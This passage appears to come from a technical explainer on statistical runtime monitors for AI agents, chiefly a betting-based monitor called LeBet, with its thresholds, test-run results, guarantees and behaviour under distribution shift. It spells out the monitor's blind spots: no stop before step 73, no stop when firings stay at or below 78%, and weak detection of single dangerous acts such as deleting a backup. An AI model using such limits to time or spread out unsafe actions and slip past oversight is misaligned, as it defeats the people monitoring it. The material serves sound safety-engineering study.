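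If the monitor fires at every step, the evidence is 1.0655⁷² ≈ 96 after 72 steps and about 103 after 73, so it passes 100 and LeBet stops the run at step 73. Each step where the monitor doesn't fire cancels the growth from about four steps where it does, so the monitor has to fire on more than 80.6% of steps for the evidence to grow in the long run. At a steady 80%, the evidence shrinks slowly, to about 0.35 after 500 steps, and LeBet would probably never stop the run. The table shows how often the monitor must have fired for the evidence to reach 100 at a given step.

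| Step | Firings needed | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 73 | 100% |
| 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 200 | 176 | 88% |
| 500 | 418 | 84% |

LeBet may in principle stop a run as early as step 50, but with these settings it cannot stop any run before step 73. It is therefore certain to miss every failure that ends before then.

On the 120 test runs, the results were:

| | Stopped | Not stopped | All |
|---|---|---|---|
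| Failed runs | 29 | 69 | 98 |
| Successful runs | 3 | 19 | 22 |

The monitor caught 30% of the failures and wrongly stopped 14% of the successes. By stopping 27% of the runs, it saved 34% of the tokens that the agent would have read and written. Among the runs that continued, the success rate was 21.6%, compared with 18.3% without the monitor. This is a reasonable result for saving money, but 30% recall would be poor for a safety monitor. Recall was low partly because the search was allowed to ignore 60% of the failures.

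Two test runs show how errors arise. In a failed run, the agent kept trying the same edit on text that wasn't in the file. In a successful run, it had already changed the right setting and was looking through documentation. The monitor fired at every step of both runs, so LeBet had identical evidence for each and stopped both at step 73.

### What LeBet guarantees

A gambler who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. In the same way, if the monitor's chance of firing in a successful run never exceeds 78%, LeBet has at most a 1% chance of wrongly stopping that run, however many times it checks. Chen and colleagues prove a similar limit under the weaker condition that the average chance up to each step stays below 78%.

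The full limit on false alarms is higher than 1% because it also has to allow for successful runs in which the monitor fires more often than the reference, and for the error in estimating the share of such runs from limited training data. With 34 successful training runs and 10% of them allowed as exceptions, these two allowances come to about 34% under the simplified formula at 90% confidence, even in the most favourable case. For comparison, the calculation for a fixed monitor with 3 false alarms in 22 successful test runs gives a false-positive rate of at most 32% with 95% confidence. The theorem also limits missed failures, but a stricter threshold for false alarms weakens that limit.

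The theorem needs no separate calibration data, so all the training runs can be used both to learn the rules and to set the reference. But it assumes that swapping some training runs for others would seldom change the monitor's behaviour much. It also assumes exchangeability among successful runs and among failed ones. A computer has checked the proof, so the mathematics is correct, but this check can't show that a particular agent meets the assumptions.

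LeBet is also unsuited to detecting single dangerous acts. If a rule fires only when the agent deletes a backup, that step multiplies the evidence by 1.0655, and the next quiet step more than cancels the increase. The ordinary rule set is better for such acts because it raises an alarm the first time a rule fires. Accumulating evidence makes more sense for patterns that develop slowly, such as repeated retries of a failed command.

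### When future runs differ from past ones

Exchangeability fails when something changes between the test and later use. Developers may retrain the agent, as in the driving study, where the same monitor prevented a smaller share of a later network's crashes. Users may also bring new kinds of tasks. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned their 300 tasks to training and testing, which makes the two groups exchangeable. Their results therefore show how the monitor performs on similar tasks with the same agent, but not on other kinds of tasks or with other agents.

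The exact guarantee does not depend on exchangeability. A shield with a threshold of zero blocks unsafe actions however the agent chooses them, so the guarantee still holds after the agent is retrained. It fails when the shield's model of the environment is no longer accurate, for example because the road is icier than in the model or the agent has gained a tool that the model does not include.

The limit on a fixed monitor's miss rate still holds after some changes. If unsafe runs become more common but the kinds and their proportions stay the same, the miss rate does not change. If the proportions change, but no kind of unsafe run makes up more than three times its former share, the miss rate can at most triple, so a limit of 1% becomes 3%. If the agent starts to do something unsafe that never occurred before, the old test sets no limit on how often the monitor misses it.

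A probabilistic safety region is more sensitive to how common unsafe runs are, because its guarantee limits the chance that a run is both unsafe and in the region. If unsafe runs become twice as common, that chance can double even when the kinds of unsafe run stay the same. Carlevaro and colleagues point out that the calibration cases must resemble the cases to which the guarantee should apply, but not necessarily the training cases. After a change, an engineer can therefore keep the classifier and use new labelled cases to choose a new cut-off.

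With its published settings, LeBet can't stop any run before step 73, or any run in which the share of firings stays at or below 78% from step 50 onwards. The limit from fair betting also holds wherever the monitor's average chance of firing stays below the reference, but without exchangeability, nobody knows how many successful runs meet that condition. On a project whose tests often fail before the code is finished, the monitor might fire on 90% of steps even when the agent will succeed. LeBet would then stop a typical successful run after about 150 steps.

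An engineer can look for such changes without new labels by checking how often each rule fires. A sharp rise or fall shows that the runs have changed, but steady rates do not prove that the monitor still catches the same share of unsafe runs, because a new danger may match no rule. Measuring the miss rate again requires new labels, and for a monitor that stops runs, some flagged runs would have to continue to the end. This is acceptable when the worst outcome is a wasted hour of computing. When the outcome could be a collision or a deleted database, those runs have to continue in a simulator or an isolated copy of the system, where they may not resemble real ones.
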